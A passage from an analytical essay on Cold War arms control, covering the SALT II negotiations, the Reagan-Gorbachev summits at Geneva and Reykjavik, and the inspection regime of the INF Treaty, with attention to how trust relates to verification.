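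Carter came into office rejecting secret diplomacy of Kissinger's kind, and Brzezinski told Dobrynin that Vance would be the main contact. Dobrynin thought a private channel would have been useful for explaining ideas in advance, but Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 test ban, had told the Soviet leaders before the inauguration that Carter wanted to cut 200 or 300 missiles. According to a record at the National Security Archive, Vance went through both proposals with Dobrynin on 21 March, and Dobrynin told him that neither could succeed. The Americans went ahead even though they had the warning a private channel would have given them.

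### Two more years

Negotiations continued for another 25 months after the framework of May 1977, partly for technical reasons. Carter's officials wanted exact wording because of the gaps in the earlier agreements, and they expected the Senate to ask how they would catch cheating. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that in July 1978 the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data its missiles transmitted during tests. The Americans also lost their monitoring station in Iran around this time. They asked for concessions on the grounds that the Senate would otherwise reject the treaty, and they did this so often that by late 1978 the Soviet government had begun to suspect a bargaining trick.

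Conflict elsewhere slowed the talks too. Soviet advisers and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, and American officials saw this as part of a Soviet plan for expansion. When Carter asked Gromyko about a Soviet general in Ethiopia, Gromyko dismissed it as a myth. American intelligence knew the names of the officers there, and Brzezinski recalled that the lie shook Carter badly. At Musgrove, Dobrynin first suggested that Gromyko might not have known the details, but conceded that Gromyko was not telling the truth if he had denied it outright. This is the clearest case of personal distrust in the Carter years. It grew out of the wider conflict and then made that conflict harder to manage. At the end of 1978, when the treaty was almost finished, Washington moved to establish full relations with China, which delayed the treaty again.

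Carter tried several times to arrange an early meeting with Brezhnev, and even offered fishing and hunting. Gromyko wanted no summit until there was a treaty to sign, and Brezhnev agreed. Dobrynin thought this was a mistake, but he also said that Brezhnev was too old to negotiate the details with Carter, who knew them well. Brezhnev also remembered Khrushchev's meeting with Kennedy in Vienna and did not want a repeat of it. A meeting in early 1977 might have shown Carter how much Vladivostok mattered to Brezhnev, though Brezhnev had already told him in letters.

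Carter and Brezhnev finally met in Vienna in June 1979 and signed SALT II. Carter remembered that they "got along quite well", according to an interview held by the National Security Archive. He handed Brezhnev a proposal for further cuts, written on a sheet from a yellow pad, but the Soviet delegation never took it up. At their leaders' insistence, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, also met his American counterpart, Harold Brown. Ustinov came away furious because he had offered concessions on troops in Europe and Brown had given him nothing in return.

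Getting along with Brezhnev in Vienna did not help Carter in the Senate, where SALT II was already in trouble. That autumn a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba took up another month. Dobrynin blamed the dispute on American intelligence, which he said had forgotten the brigade was there. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, though both governments kept observing most of its limits for several years.

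## Reagan and Gorbachev: from Geneva to Reykjavik

After Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, no American president met a Soviet leader for more than six years. Then Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met twice in eleven months, at Geneva in November 1985 and at Reykjavik in October 1986. They signed no arms treaty at either summit, and the second broke up in disagreement. Yet people on both sides came to believe that later arms treaties began with these meetings, which are the strongest Cold War case for the argument that personal rapport between leaders helps arms control.

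### A hostile president who wrote letters

Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders well before he softened his public tone. In April 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt, he wrote Leonid Brezhnev a warm personal letter. Some of his closest advisers thought this naive and dangerous, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The "Fireside summit"*, and it led nowhere. He also hated nuclear weapons. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe his 1979 visit to the underground centre in Colorado that watches for missile attacks. The general in charge told him that one large Soviet missile would destroy the centre, and that the centre could give an American city at most ten to fifteen minutes' warning.

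Reagan nevertheless raised military spending sharply as president, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, many of them in space, that could shoot down missiles. Reagan thought such a shield would make nuclear weapons pointless, but the Soviet government thought it would help the United States strike first.

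As a hypothetical example, a shield that can stop 1,000 warheads is nearly useless against 10,000. But if its owner attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of them, the shield can stop all the rest. If both countries have already halved their arsenals, the first strike has to destroy only 80 per cent. Deep cuts would therefore make even a mediocre shield more dangerous, so Gorbachev had good reason to refuse later to settle arms cuts and missile defence separately.

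In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing everyone on board. In November the KGB warned that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a surprise attack. Reagan was shocked that Soviet officials could seriously fear such an attack. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech, in which he imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple meeting and finding how much they had in common. Hunt and Reynolds think the war scare prompted the speech. But 1984 was also an election year, and a January 1983 presidential directive had already listed negotiation as an aim of American policy.

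The softer tone achieved little at first. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died 13 months later. In January 1985, while Chernenko was still in office, US Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded the Soviet government to return to the arms talks it had walked out of in 1983.

The Politburo chose Gorbachev as leader on 11 March 1985. He was 54, had travelled in the West, and thought that the Soviet economy needed reform. Reagan wrote to him that day and invited him to Washington. Gorbachev replied that trust was "an especially sensitive thing" and would suffer if Reagan spoke one way in private and another way to an audience. In April Reagan explained that he saw SDI as a way to abolish nuclear weapons. In June Gorbachev answered that it would put "attack space weapons" above the Soviet Union. Neither man had changed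 his position by the time they met. The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) summarises these letters.

### Two days in Geneva

Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, opposed the Geneva summit. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Shultz talked a wavering Reagan into it and kept Weinberger off the plane. The two governments had not drafted a closing statement. In *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva*, the White House adviser Jack Matlock (1985) lists three private talks, four full sessions and two dinners.

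In the first private talk, Reagan said that countries build arms because they mistrust each other, not the other way around, and he wanted to deal with the suspicions first. Gorbachev wanted the meeting to produce something on the arms race, and warned that people would call them both irresponsible if it did not. He joked that he did not wake up every day wondering where to arrange a revolution. According to the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (1985), he finished by passing on an unpublished Soviet forecast of a major earthquake in California or Nevada, a friendly gesture that required no concession from him.

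That afternoon they talked beside a fire in a pool house on the lake. They discussed halving their strategic weapons, and Gorbachev insisted on limiting SDI as well, though he said that on a human level he could understand how the idea of strategic defence had captured Reagan's imagination. By the time they left, they had agreed to hold further summits in Washington and Moscow.

The next morning they quarrelled over the central issue, missile defence in space, and neither would take the other's word on it. Gorbachev said a weapon that could hit missiles from space could also hit targets on the ground, and that he had to plan for the worst. Reagan offered to open American laboratories to Soviet scientists and to share any shield that worked. Gorbachev replied that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. The record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's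 *Cold War* (1985) describes him asking twice, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack, and interrupting the answer. Reagan said that nobody could tell the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence.

In their joint statement, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither side would seek military superiority. They also supported the idea of halving strategic weapons and of an interim agreement on medium-range missiles. The sentence about nuclear war was Reagan's, and Gorbachev welcomed it. It did not commit either side to destroy any weapons, but it helped Gorbachev at home, where he emphasised it and played down their quarrel.

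Reagan told his chief of staff during the Geneva summit that "you could almost get to like the guy". Long afterwards, Gorbachev recalled that he and Reagan had trusted each other there. But a week after the summit he told Communist Party officials that the main American positions had not changed and that Reagan was "maneuvering". He also complained privately that Reagan was facile and intransigent. A Soviet leader could hardly tell party officials that he had come to trust Reagan, so the speech is weak evidence of his feelings. But his private complaints make it hard to believe that he had stopped calculating, as Wheeler's strongest kind of trust requires.

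The letters are better evidence that the meeting mattered. In April 1985, Reagan wrote to Gorbachev that he was struck by his description of SDI as an offensive weapon. In early December, after the meeting, Reagan wrote that he was struck by Gorbachev's *conviction* on this point, and tried to reassure him. He had known about the fear for months, but seems to have taken it as sincere only after watching Gorbachev lose his temper over it. According to the State Department, Reagan told Gorbachev at Reykjavik that this concern had led him to propose, in July 1986, that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles and share the benefits of any defences. Holmes and Wheeler would expect this sequence, in which a leader learned something in person that letters had not conveyed, saw that his own programme frightened the other side, and changed an offer because of it.

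### From one summit to the next

The goodwill faded quickly. In January 1986 Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 and gave Reagan one day's notice. Reagan called it, at the very least, "a hell of a propaganda move" and stopped writing to Gorbachev by hand in quiet protest. But when Weinberger and others dismissed the plan as a stunt, Reagan told them to reply that the United States shared the plan's overall goals and wanted to work out the details.

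In April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Gorbachev told the Politburo that this small puff had shown them what a nuclear war would be like. Lower oil prices were cutting Soviet income, and in early October he warned his advisers that without compromise the country would be drawn into an arms race and lose, because it was at the limit of its capabilities.

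On 15 September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the talks had not moved since Geneva, and suggested a quick meeting in Iceland or London. American officials saw the meeting as preparation for a later summit in Washington. Ken Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, told Klein that briefers had said Gorbachev needed a "grip-and-grin" photo opportunity to help him at home.

### The offers at Reykjavik

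Gorbachev instead brought a package. At the first session on 11 October, recorded in the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986), he made these proposals:

- Both countries would halve their strategic weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried the Americans.
- They would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, and he would no longer count British and French weapons against the American total.
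- Neither would withdraw from the 1972 ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and both would confine research on space weapons to laboratories.
- They would begin talks on ending nuclear tests.

He also said he would accept any inspections that were necessary, including visits to sites.

Reagan welcomed much of this but refused the limit on SDI. He proposed to address the fear of a first strike by having both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed a shield. In the afternoon he read out a paper of detailed counter-offers. Gorbachev passed him a sheet of figures and proposed cutting every category in half. Reagan wanted his experts to look at it, but Gorbachev said the experts had been serving up the same porridge for years. When Reagan again promised to share SDI, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

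Paul Nitze, the veteran American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev worked through most of the night and came close to agreeing to halve strategic weapons. The next morning the leaders agreed on limits for medium-range missiles. Each country would have none in Europe and 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American territory. According to the State Department, Gorbachev then asked when the United States would start making concessions. Reagan quoted Marx to explain why Americans distrusted Soviet motives, and Gorbachev complained about the "evil empire". He still thought a "man-to-man relationship" was possible. The leaders nearly ended the summit at lunchtime, but agreed to meet once more.

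At that last session they compared drafts, which the State Department quotes in full. The final versions differed as follows:

| | Soviet draft | American draft |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| Next five years | Eliminate all remaining strategic weapons | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| SDI research in those ten years | Test space-based parts only in laboratories | Do whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permits |
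| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise |

The American draft would have left in place bombers and cruise missiles, where the United States had the advantage. When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan imagined the two of them returning to Iceland ten years later, each with his country's last missile, and giving a party for the whole world.

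Nobody had worked out how to verify abolition, and neither leader had consulted his allies about it. Hunt and Reynolds find the minutes unclear on whether the two men were discussing all nuclear weapons, strategic weapons or only ballistic missiles. The two leaders had discovered that they shared a sincere wish, but this fell well short of an agreement. Still, it is hard to imagine most other Cold War leaders getting that far.

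### One word, and a favour

The leaders then returned to SDI. The two governments disagreed about what testing the ABM Treaty allowed, and the American wording would have left that dispute open. Gorbachev offered to allow mock-ups and prototypes if they stayed in the laboratory. Reagan said researchers eventually had to test their work outdoors. He had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and conservatives were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a *durak*, a dummy, if he cut his missiles while the Americans tested weapons in space.

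Then Reagan appealed to their relationship. He said he had believed since Geneva that they could get along as no American and Soviet leaders ever had, and asked Gorbachev to give way as a favour to him. Gorbachev answered that he would have understood a request to buy grain because American farmers were struggling, but that Reagan was asking him to give up a point of principle. Reagan asked again, and Gorbachev said he could not do it.

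Reykjavik may be the clearest test of what rapport could do, and it ended without a deal. Even perfect trust in Reagan might not have been enough, because the proposed deal was to run until the end of 1996 and Reagan would leave office in January 1989. Like Brezhnev in 1977, Gorbachev had to consider whether later presidents would keep to it.

Gorbachev said Reagan had not taken a single major step towards him. They gathered their papers, and as they walked out Gorbachev sent his regards to Nancy Reagan. They shook hands on the steps. The photographs show both men haggard and tense. At the air base, Reagan told an American audience that confining SDI to laboratories "would have killed our defensive shield".

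### Why a failed summit came to look like a success

Gorbachev changed his tone within hours. The Politburo had told him to make everything public if Reagan did not respond, but he chose not to. On the flight home he told his team that he was "even more of an optimist after Reykjavik". This is better evidence than the memoirs because he said it before anyone knew how things would turn out, though a leader returning with nothing has reasons to sound optimistic. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser, thought the meeting had convinced Gorbachev that he and Reagan could do real business. Matlock called the extent of agreement on key points unprecedented.

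Another reason, which does not depend on how the leaders felt, is that each government now knew how far the other might go. Once Gorbachev had offered to remove his medium-range missiles from Europe and accept inspectors, negotiators could return to those offers. *Reykjavik Summit* traces both the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and the 1991 strategic arms treaty to areas of tentative agreement there. Leaders who disliked each other could in principle have bargained the same way, although Gorbachev might not have revealed so much of his position to someone he thought was hopeless.

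Reykjavik did not look like a turning point that autumn. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was appalled at the talk of abolishing nuclear weapons and got Reagan to reaffirm nuclear deterrence. The American military chiefs objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. The White House announced it would stop observing the SALT II limits, and Gorbachev told colleagues that the Americans were doing nothing in the spirit of Reykjavik.

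On 30 October, 18 days after the summit broke up over laboratories, the Politburo agreed to accept testing anywhere except in space. But it decided not to tell the Americans until they had said what they meant by "laboratory". A Soviet official hinted to Shultz that there was room to move, and Shultz wanted negotiators to discuss which tests to allow. But Weinberger persuaded Reagan to forbid any new limit on SDI. Because the Americans would not discuss their position, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, never revealed the concession. It might still not have satisfied Reagan, who wanted to be free to test in space, but neither side found out.

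### Untying the package

At Reykjavik Gorbachev had made every part of his package depend on the limit to SDI. Over the winter that condition became less useful. Reports that Reagan's officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua badly weakened him. His party also lost the Senate in November 1986, and he feared the new Congress would cut SDI's budget, so the programme looked less threatening than it had in October.

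On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memo. Yakovlev argued that the individual offers were still good, but that tying them together let the Americans present the package as Moscow's final position and avoid an agreement on anything. The next day the Politburo agreed to "untie" the package, so the two governments could negotiate a treaty on medium-range missiles without settling SDI. Gorbachev told his colleagues that dealing with the United States was difficult but they were "doomed to it".

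Yakovlev's argument did not depend on Gorbachev trusting Reagan. Rapport may still have mattered, since Gorbachev might not have dropped his main demand if he had believed Reagan was preparing a first strike. The National Security Archive's editors think he learned at Geneva that SDI came from Reagan's own horror of nuclear war. That may have made the risk of dropping the demand easier to accept, but he had known it for 15 months by then, and he had held out at Reykjavik anyway.

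### Four explanations for the Soviet change

Wheeler argues that trust between Reagan and Gorbachev let each read the other's signals correctly. If meeting Reagan changed Soviet policy, most of the change should have come after they met in Geneva in November 1985, but some of it came earlier. On 14 March 1985, three days after taking over, Gorbachev told the Afghan leader that Soviet troops could not stay in Afghanistan forever. He also proposed halving nuclear arsenals before he went to Geneva. The concession of February 1987 is also hard to explain by trust, because it came after months in which Gorbachev thought Reagan was backing away from what they had discussed.

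Rapport better explains why Reagan and Gorbachev kept talking after Reykjavik ended so badly, and why Reagan overruled advisers who thought every Soviet offer was a trick. But it had limits even on the American side. In May 1987 Reagan assured William Buckley, a conservative friend, that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire", though he may have been saying what Buckley wanted to hear.

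The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001), give most weight to Soviet economic decline. They argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind, could not afford its military burden, and was losing increasingly by staying outside the networks through which Western companies shared technology and production. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet output. Even a limited response to SDI would have cost another $30 billion to $40 billion. In September 1985, before Gorbachev had met Reagan, American intelligence analysts already expected the economy to make him willing to spend less on defence.

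This explains well why Soviet leaders wanted relief, and the fall in oil prices helps explain Gorbachev's hurry in 1986. It is less useful for predicting how they would seek that relief. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to hold out for limits on SDI in October, since he could not afford to compete, but also a reason to stop holding out in February, since he needed an agreement. Andropov and Chernenko made no such offers, but Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the pressure was still building and that neither man lived long enough to respond to it.

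The third explanation is Gorbachev's own ideas. As early as 1982 Chernyaev had sketched a programme of leaving Afghanistan, staying out of Eastern Europe's affairs, removing medium-range missiles from Europe and cutting the armed forces. Gorbachev promoted people who thought this way. He came to believe that the Soviet Union needed only "reasonable sufficiency", enough weapons to defend itself without matching every American one. If this explanation is right, Soviet policy should have started to change when he took office in March 1985, whoever was the American president, and it did. But the effect of his ideas is hard to separate from that of economics, because the same ideas had been available under Brezhnev and the failing economy helped to get them adopted.

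Some of what happened between the summits was due to Shultz and Shevardnadze. In July 1985 Gorbachev replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Shevardnadze, and Shultz soon got on much better with the new minister than anyone had with Gromyko. Shultz had already brought about the return to talks in January 1985, before Shevardnadze arrived, and the deadlock of late 1986 came when Weinberger won the argument in Washington. Both events fit the idea that progress depended on the two ministers controlling policy. But both ministers depended on their leaders. Shevardnadze had no foreign policy experience and owed his job to Gorbachev, and Shultz could do little when Reagan sided with Weinberger.

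Reagan's letters to Soviet leaders offer a rough test of whether another pair would have reached the same result. He got almost nothing from writing personally to Brezhnev and both of his short-lived successors, but similar letters to Gorbachev led to two summits. The comparison is imperfect because other things also changed in those years, including the arrival of American missiles in Europe from late 1983. Still, it suggests that Gorbachev mattered more than Reagan's talent for friendship. Gromyko, who sat in the same Politburo and knew the state of the economy, grumbled at the concession of 30 October. Under him, the Soviet Union would probably have made smaller and later offers.

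It is harder to judge how a different American president would have done. One with no attachment to SDI could have agreed to confine its testing to laboratories and left Reykjavik with an agreement to halve strategic weapons. But that president might not have agreed to come at such short notice, would almost certainly not have talked about abolishing nuclear weapons, and would have had more trouble defending a deal to the conservatives who trusted Reagan.

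## The INF Treaty and its inspections

Once the Soviet Union stopped insisting on limits to SDI, the two governments finished a treaty on medium-range missiles in just over nine months. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It abolished a class of nuclear weapons and let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases. Although the two leaders got on unusually well, their governments still checked each other unusually closely, so scholars use the treaty to argue about whether inspection replaces trust or depends on it.

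### What the treaty banned

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. NATO worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit any target in Western Europe. In response, the United States had begun deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe in late 1983.

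Soviet concessions produced most of the final terms. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to include missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and to give up the SS-20s he had planned to keep in Asia. He also gave up the new SS-23, although Soviet officials said it could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the ban. One of the last obstacles was West Germany's 72 old Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads. The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's missiles. In August Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, promised to scrap them if the superpowers scrapped theirs.

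According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169. More than two-thirds of the 2,692 missiles destroyed were Soviet.

### How each side checked the other

The two governments first exchanged lists of the number of missiles and launchers at each base, along with the base's coordinates. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) reproduces these lists. Each government had to update its list every six months and report any missile moved between sites within 48 hours of completing the move.

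Inspectors then checked the lists. In July and August 1988, teams of up to ten could make "baseline" visits to count what was at each site. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Inspection on this scale was new. A 1986 agreement reached in Stockholm let foreign officers inspect large military exercises in Europe, but they made only five such inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

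Each side also watched the other destroy its missiles. Teams of up to 20 inspectors checked the number and type of missiles against what the owner had announced, and stayed until the work was complete. Each country could get rid of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them. After a base closed, inspectors could visit it to confirm that it was empty.

Short-notice visits were meant to deter either side from bringing missiles back. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. A team flew to an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Washington, and named the site it wanted to inspect only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle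 or container large enough to hold a banned item. Only the hosts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. If American inspectors had chosen at random, 20 visits a year would have taken them to any one of the 130 sites about once in six and a half years, so they needed satellites and other intelligence to decide where to look.

Up to 30 inspectors from each country could also live beside a missile plant in the other and watch its gates around the clock. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, because workers there assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20. They could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant, take images of the contents of missile canisters, and look inside eight canisters a year. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket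 motors for the Pershing II.

Either government could take a dispute to a Special Verification Commission. Like the commission that handled complaints about the SALT agreements, it was a forum where the two sides could settle disputes, and it had no power to rule on who was right. The inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, after 13 years, but the ban had no expiry date and stayed in force until the treaty ended in 2019.

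### One warhead or three

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators worried that a canister supposedly holding an SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. But the SS-25 had one warhead, while the SS-20 had three, and nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons that a detector outside the canister can pick up.

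The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In summer 1989 an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. At a converted base, inspectors measured every canister from the outside. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, they accepted the missile as legal. If not, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open.

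If the number of neutrons rose in proportion to the number of warheads, an SS-20 would read 200 per cent above the benchmark for an SS-25. The 50 per cent margin was therefore wide enough to allow for ordinary variation without missing a substitution. Opening a canister at random was a much weaker check, since at a base with nine canisters it would find a single hidden missile only one time in nine. The detectors also let the Soviet side keep most of its missiles covered. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the neutron measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

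### "Trust, but verify"

Suzanne Massie, who wrote about Russian culture and advised Reagan informally, told The World (2014) that she taught him the rhyming Russian proverb *doveryai, no proveryai* ("trust, but verify") over lunch just before he left for Reykjavik. She said that Russians like to talk in proverbs and that this one might be useful. The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* suggests that she may have heard it from Dmitri Shagin, a young dissident in Leningrad. When Reagan used it at the signing ceremony, Gorbachev interrupted, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan answered, "I like it," according to the Reagan Library's transcript (2020). The audience laughed, but the line also reassured American conservatives who disliked the treaty.

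Many of those conservatives wanted the strictest inspections possible. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Allies, especially West Germany, had already delayed the plan by objecting that it would open bases on their territory to Soviet inspectors. According to Time, some American hard-liners saw the demand as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty.

Moscow instead accepted strict inspections. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz more inspection than the Americans were ready for, and in August his foreign minister proposed very strict checks on missile sites and factories. Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, and the FBI, the CIA and some allies objected. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors "tramping through a Martin-Marietta missile facility" infuriated his colleagues. In late August, American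 negotiators limited their demand for challenge inspections to a few facilities.

The administration said that it no longer needed the tougher rules, because a worldwide ban would leave no legal factories or launch sites to inspect. This is partly right, since a total ban makes violations easier to prove. A single missile is enough, whereas if each side may keep 100 warheads, inspectors have to tell 100 from 110. But a ban does not help inspectors find a missile at a site they cannot enter. The other reason, according to Reagan's message to the Senate (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*), was that the short-notice inspections also had to protect "sensitive intelligence and defense facilities". In a talk published by the National Academies Press, the American inspection chief said that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime and that he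 could inspect only 133 listed sites.

Khrushchev had refused inspectors in 1963 partly because they would have seen how weak his country was. The Americans had a similar problem in 1987, though with different secrets, and the earlier model of restraint can include it. In that model, a leader with good verification should hold back if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If exposing secrets to inspectors lowers the leader's payoff from joining the agreement by *c*, restraint is worth 4*p* − 1 − *c* and racing is still worth *p* + 1. He then needs *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, to be at least (2 + *c*)/3. If *c* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If *c* is more than about 0.57, the threshold passes the 0.86 that he would need with no verification, and the inspectors make an agreement harder to reach.

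### Missiles that were not on the list

In December 1988 Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, told a journalist in Latvia that the Soviet side was fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably". About 150 inspections had supported this. Neither he nor anyone else in the American government knew that the Soviet Union had given 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

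The Soviet government declared in October 1989 that it had destroyed all its SS-23s. The secret came out through politics in March 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when the East Germans announced that they were destroying some of their own. As the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) explains, Moscow said it had broken no rule, because it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty and the three countries that received them were not parties to it. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

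The inspection system could do very little about this. Inspectors could visit listed Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but they had no right to inspect another country's army. Even the original American plan might not have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* had pointed out in January 1988 that a government needs intelligence to know where to demand an inspection, and in this case American intelligence suspected nothing. Once the missiles were known, the United States could only press their owners to give them up. By 1997 it had secured the destruction of the parts that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads, and Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed their missiles. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* says that all the East European missiles were destroyed between 1991 and 2002, and that the individual countries decided to do this.

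The 72 missiles amounted to about 4 per cent of what the Soviet Union destroyed, too few to matter much militarily. They mattered more as evidence about Gorbachev. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, argued that if Gorbachev had known about the missiles, he had deceived the Americans, and if he had not, they were making treaties with a man who did not control his own military. Hyde also thought it hypocritical of Moscow to have complained about West Germany's Pershings while hiding missiles it had given to its own allies. He had long been sceptical of arms control, and when he wrote, nobody had established when the transfers took place. But it is hard to disagree with his conclusion that arms control had become "at least partly an exercise in trust", despite American efforts at verification.

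### Does inspection replace trust?

Americans usually saw inspection as a substitute for trust during the Cold War, and that view outlasted the Soviet Union. As secretary of state, John Kerry defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by saying that not one sentence of it depended on promises or trust.

Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, take the opposite view, that inspection depends on trust, and apply it to the INF Treaty. They argue that Gorbachev made himself vulnerable by accepting inspectors, so he had to believe that Reagan meant no harm and could deliver, although the Iran arms scandal had weakened the president and his term was running out. If the talks failed, Gorbachev would have to face his own hard-liners with nothing to show for his concessions. He had already faced such opposition in 1986, when he accepted inspections of military exercises.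 The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed him, and Marshal Akhromeyev accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason".

The United States made few concessions in return, but Wheeler and colleagues think it was enough that Reagan did not exploit the Soviet concessions. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, recalled that the administration deliberately avoided gloating about them in public.

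Some of the evidence fits this argument badly. When Gorbachev offered Shultz far-reaching inspections in April 1987, he also accused the Americans of "extortion" and of disrespecting their partner. Two days later he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and he attributed Shultz's attitude to his ties to the military-industrial complex. In his memoirs, however, he called the same meeting a milestone. The remarks from 1987 deserve more weight, and they do not suggest that he was acting out of trust, although he may have thought better of Reagan than of Shultz.

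Gorbachev also had a strong interest in the treaty, whatever he thought of Reagan, because it removed American missiles that could reach Soviet targets very quickly. Some scholars add that he risked little, since the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads. Wheeler and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is how much risk the people involved thought they were taking, and Akhromeyev evidently thought it was a great deal. This is a fair reply about the politics, but it does not show that Gorbachev himself thought the risk was great.

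In August 1987 the Americans asked for less inspection, in the same week that Reagan accused the Soviet Union of massacring civilians in Afghanistan. They had realised that inspectors would see things they wanted to hide. This counts against the idea that inspection is a substitute for trust, which implies that the Americans would ask for less as they came to trust Moscow more. The strictness of an inspection regime may therefore be better evidence of what each side wants to hide than of how far it trusts the other. Alecsandru calls this conflict between inspection and secrecy the "transparency-security trade-off", a term from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. She also criticises Wheeler and colleagues for looking only at Gorbachev's trust in Reagan and neglecting Reagan's part in creating it.

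Inspections reduce a leader's need to trust that a rival will keep an agreement, but they increase the need to trust that the rival will not misuse what its inspectors see. Gorbachev could let American inspectors in without being sure that the United States would comply, but he needed some confidence that they were not a cover for preparing an attack. Some trust in a rival's compliance is still necessary, as the SS-23s show, because every inspection system leaves places that nobody checks.

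Wheeler and colleagues concede that Reagan and Gorbachev needed strict inspections, however much they trusted each other, because neither could have won over the sceptics in his own government without them. A senator who had never met Gorbachev had no reason to rely on Reagan's impression of him, but could read an inspection report.

The inspections also brought together people far below the two leaders in rank. Jack Matlock, by then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet willingness to accept inspections became a symbol of growing trust between the two countries. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had "the greatest respect" for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. Others made lasting friendships, and a few inspectors married young linguists whom the Soviet defence ministry had hired to work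 with them.

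## Which agreements outlasted the leaders who made them

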